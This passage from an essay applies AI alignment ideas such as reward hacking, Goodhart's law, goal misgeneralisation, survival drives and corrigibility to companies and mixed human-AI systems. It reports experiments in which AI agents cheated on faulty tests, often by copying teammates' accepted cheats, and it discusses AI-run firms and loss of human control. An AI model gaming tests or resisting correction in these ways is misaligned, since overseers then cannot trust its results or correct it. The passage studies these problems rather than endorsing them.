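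Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, so agents could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, the agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted, and 94% cheated when it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

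Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

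The choice of model mattered here too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Working in a team was not enough to start the cheating. According to Vaid, most of the first cheats happened because the teams' instructions included a sentence that guaranteed acceptance for any code that passed the tests agents could see. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

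An agent that copies a teammate's cheating was arguably never aligned, even if it passed a test on its own. If "aligned" means that an agent obeys the rule whatever its teammates do, a team of aligned agents won't break the rule. But developers would then have to test each agent among badly behaved teammates, because testing it alone wouldn't be enough. The stronger definition also doesn't address the harm in the news program, which came partly from how the agents divided and reviewed the work.

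Both studies concern only AI agents. A person on the team might notice cheating and complain, or might trust whatever the automated check had accepted. Vaid cites older research in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had, so adding people would not necessarily solve the problem. A company that combines staff and software should test them together, including when they can see signs that others have cheated.

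### Targets that leave something out

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. It carries over to mixed systems more easily than any other concept in the table, because it requires only that some person or program responds to the measure, not that the whole system has a goal.

Suppose the letting firm's manager has 32 hours a week to divide between finding tenants and arranging repairs. If she spends x hours on tenants and y on repairs, the value to the firm is √x + √y, so each extra hour on either task is worth less than the one before. An even split gives √16 + √16 = 8. Head office then starts paying her a bonus based only on √x, because new tenancies are easy to count, so she spends all 32 hours on tenants. The measured score rises from 4 to 5.7, while the value to the firm falls from 8 to 5.7.

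Economists study such cases in *principal-agent theory*, where a principal delegates work to someone with different interests and better information. They call anyone who acts for a principal an "agent", whether or not that person or thing passes the tests in the earlier sections. In the example, head office could pay an inspector to make sure the manager splits her time evenly. This would be worthwhile if the inspector cost less than 8 − 5.7 = 2.3. If the inspector cost more, head office would do better to scrap the bonus, provided the manager then returned to her old habits.

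The theory works well for mixed systems because it examines one relationship at a time. An investigator can ask what the board rewards managers for, what managers reward staff for, and what the vendor trained the software to maximise, without first deciding whether the company is one agent. *How to Count AIs* applies the same reasoning to people who use AI agents. These users can't check every decision because checking would cost more than the agent saves.

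Principal-agent theory usually takes the agent's preferences as given and looks for the right incentives. Engineers can also try to change what a program tends to do, which head office can hardly do with its manager. A mixed system needs both approaches, and they can interfere with each other. If the vendor trains the software to prioritize repairs but the manager still earns her bonus from new tenancies, she has a reason to overrule it.

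No bonus scheme or software target can cover every situation. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an *incomplete contract*, and nearly all employment contracts are incomplete. They work because laws, customs and ordinary decency fill many of the gaps. The manager's bonus scheme may not cover gas leaks, but she knows not to rent out a flat that has one. If she isn't sure, she can ask a colleague or imagine explaining herself to a judge.

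A misspecified target that did little harm while people applied it may do much more harm when software takes over, even if its wording stays the same. Language models are trained on a lot of text about laws and customs, so they may fill some gaps as a person would. Shen and colleagues' tests show that knowing the customs isn't always enough. Single agents considered ethics without a specific reminder, but in teams, constraints often disappeared when a managing agent left them out of a narrow task. So when a company replaces staff with software, it should find out which unwritten rules the staff were applying.

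### Learning the wrong lesson

*How to Count AIs* compares training an AI model to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors. The puppy may learn to avoid the living room but conclude that the bedroom is allowed. Its behaviour fits every lesson it received, but it has learned a different rule from the one its owner intended.

An organisation learns through promotions, bonuses, complaints and precedents. Suppose demand for flats rises for ten years, and head office keeps promoting managers who raise rents, intending to reward good judgement about the market. When demand falls, these managers use their skill to keep advertised rents high. They add free furniture, offer a month without rent and leave flats empty rather than cut the rent. The firm has learned to pursue high rents instead of rents that fit demand.

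Goal misgeneralisation applies only if the system remains competent in the new situation. The landlord who charged high rents every summer after a university opened had failed to adapt, whereas the promoted managers do adapt, but towards the wrong outcome. So before saying that a company has generalised a goal wrongly, we need evidence that it has a goal. The test of changing the consequences can provide that evidence.

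The problem is also harder to diagnose in a company than in a model. Engineers can retrain a model on different examples and compare the results, which isn't possible with a company's history. A company's lessons are also spread across people's habits, written rules and software, and may generalise differently in each.

Vaid's experiments illustrate the last point for AI agents. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%. The habit seems to have carried over mostly through the conversation and hardly at all through the notes. In a company, a bad habit might similarly spread more through people who move to a new department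 than through the manual they bring with them, but that is a guess until somebody tests it with people.

### Survival and resources

An AI system with almost any lasting goal has a reason to keep running and acquire resources, because both would help it reach the goal. Alignment researchers worry about these instrumental drives because they could lead a system with a harmless goal to resist being switched off.

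Companies often behave as if they had such drives. Kuipers attributes this to something like natural selection, because companies that don't accumulate and protect wealth disappear. He also points out that "increasing shareholder value" really means increasing the assets the company controls. If all the shareholders tried to withdraw their money, the company might not survive, so it has a reason to persuade them to leave it in.

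Selection can produce survivors that seem to want to survive even though none of them does. In a hypothetical example, 100 companies keep cash reserves and 100 pay everything out, each following its founder's habit. Each year, 95% of the companies with reserves survive, compared with 80% of those without. After ten years, about 60 companies with reserves remain (100 × 0.95¹⁰) and about 11 without (100 × 0.8¹⁰). The share of companies with reserves has risen from 50% to about 85%, although no company has changed its behaviour.

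To find out whether a particular company pursues survival, we need to see what it does when the danger changes. A company with a survival drive would build up reserves when a recession threatened and spend them when it was safer. A better test is what an organization does when survival no longer serves its official goal. If a charity exists to eliminate a disease and looks for another one after the first disappears, it may have a drive to survive, though it may also have reasonably decided that disbanding a good team would be wasteful.

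*How to Count AIs* makes a bolder argument about selection. It proposes the *A-corp*, a new legal form for companies that people own and AI agents run. Every legal act of an A-corp would require a digital key. The article argues that A-corps would become coherent agents without anybody designing them that way.

The first is incentives. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and under the proposal they could hold these only through an A-corp. The agent with the master key would therefore share control only with agents whose goals it trusted. Suppose one copy of a model holds the key and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, while another copy has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The first might give the second a short-lived permission to compare prices for the ride to the airport, but it wouldn't let the second buy the tickets.

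The second reason is selection. If the keyholder misjudges another agent and gives it full control, each will hurry to spend the money on its own goal before the other can. The A-corp then runs out of money and can no longer pay for the computing power its agents need. After many such failures, most of the surviving A-corps will be ones whose powerful members share a goal.

The argument is plausible, but human companies have competed for centuries, and Cyert and March still described them as coalitions whose conflicts never get resolved. AI agents might do better because they can copy themselves and monitor one another quickly. But selection favours whatever keeps a company solvent, which might be a patent or a powerful ally rather than a coherent goal. Selection is also weak where organisations can survive failure, as many public agencies do.

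Hammond and colleagues suggest another way a group could develop a goal. Its agents may come to rely on one another so much that the group acts to preserve itself, even though none of them would do so alone. They call their discussion of emergent goals quite speculative.

For a mixed system, we also have to say what counts as its survival. *How to Count AIs* defines the survival of an A-corp legally, so shutting down one copy of a model doesn't count as shutting down the A-corp. The letting firm could likewise scrap its pricing software and carry on. Any resistance might come from the vendor, who wants to keep the contract, or from a manager who doesn't want to set rents by hand. An observer who saw only that the software was hard to remove could easily attribute the resistance to the wrong agent.

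### Accepting correction

A corrigible AI system lets its operators change its goals or switch it off, even if this prevents it from achieving its current goals. The people who can correct a company include its board, regulators, courts and customers. Some of them are part of the company, and they may disagree about what needs correcting.

A deterred company can look like a corrigible one, because both may stop an unlawful practice after a regulator intervenes. Suppose a lender that cares only about profit earns £2 million a year from such a practice and has a one in ten chance each year of a £15 million fine. The expected fine is £1.5 million a year, so the lender continues. If the regulator raises the fine to £25 million, the expected fine rises to £2.5 million and the lender stops. If budget cuts then halve the chance of detection, the expected fine falls to £1.25 million and the lender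 resumes the practice, which a lender that had accepted the correction would not do.

Kuipers thinks that many companies behave like this lender, treating penalties as a cost of doing business and lobbying to change laws that get in their way. Lobbying is more worrying for corrigibility, because the company is trying to change whoever corrects it. He attributes the problem to companies' lack of a conscience, since they can't feel shame or guilt. He suggests that a company might use its members' sense of right and wrong instead of subordinating it to profit.

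Deterrence may still be enough for many purposes. *How to Count AIs* relies on it for A-corps, which would obey the law to protect their property whether or not the AI agents inside cared about the law. This works only if authorities detect violations reliably and the A-corp has enough property to lose.

#### Retraining people

Engineers can overwrite a model's weights, keep the old version, and run both on the same cases to see what changed. Head office can't do this to its manager, but it can explain a new policy, change her bonus or replace her. She may misunderstand the policy, pretend to follow it, or leave and take what she knows with her. She also has rights that limit what head office may do to change her mind.

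Correcting one part of a mixed system may not correct the whole system. After the letting firm's market reversed, the manager stopped following the software and got 60% of the rents right on her own. If head office retrains the software but she doesn't hear about it or no longer trusts it, the firm stays at 60%. To reach 80% again, the software has to be retrained and the manager has to start following it again.

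Timing may also matter. In one of Vaid's experiments, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. For teams of AI agents, it would be sensible to remove a bad example from the shared record as well as mark it as wrong. A company can't do the same with its staff, because it can't make them forget that somebody got a bonus for bad loans.

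People also have the advantage over obedient software that they can refuse. A board could very easily correct a company whose staff accepted every instruction, but if the board was at fault, nobody inside would stand in its way. The rest of society sometimes depends on employees who object, resign or go to the press. So we shouldn't want every part of a mixed system to be corrigible by the part above it. It is more important that objections reach somebody with the authority to act on them, which didn't happen in the teams that cut objectors out of their emails.

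#### When no one can correct the whole

Some systems have nobody who can correct them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings for AI agents: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the last two settings, failures between agents can be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

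Their report deals mainly with agents interacting with other agents, but its basic question of who could act on a failure is also useful for mixed systems. If the letting firm's software is at fault, head office can act. If rents go wrong because several landlords' programs react to one another, correcting any one landlord's program may achieve little. The problem then is that nobody has the power to change the whole system, and calling it "incorrigible" would wrongly suggest that it resists correction.

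### Harm that nobody pursues

Most alignment research on catastrophic risk concerns AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system or group of systems seeking power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. They put labour's share of US output at around 60%, and consumer spending at around 70%. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because businesses need their labour. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even autocrats a reason to keep the population reasonably content.

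If AI does most of this work, these reasons weaken. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that don't. People earn less and have less influence over what companies produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need for its citizens' consent. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that gain from the shift can use their money to influence politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

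Suppose every landlord in a town replaces its manager with software to save money. Tenants can then no longer find a manager who might allow them an extra week to pay. No landlord wants this outcome, and the landlords as a group don't pursue it either. Tests for a common goal would correctly be negative, even though these tenants are worse off. Fining one landlord would only put it at a disadvantage, but requiring every landlord to offer human review could fix the problem.

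The larger-scale argument is much less certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, including this one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. AI has kept improving quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, so that assumption has held so far. But these accounts also require people's work to lose most of its economic value, and voters and governments to fail to respond in time, and better AI alone doesn't guarantee either.

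Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how much influence people have lost. For a single organisation, an investigator could start by asking what would stop if its staff refused to carry on. Caseworkers at a benefits office can halt a scheme they believe is unlawful if the office can't send out demands for repayment without them. If the letters go out automatically, refusing to work won't stop the scheme, whatever goal the office has.
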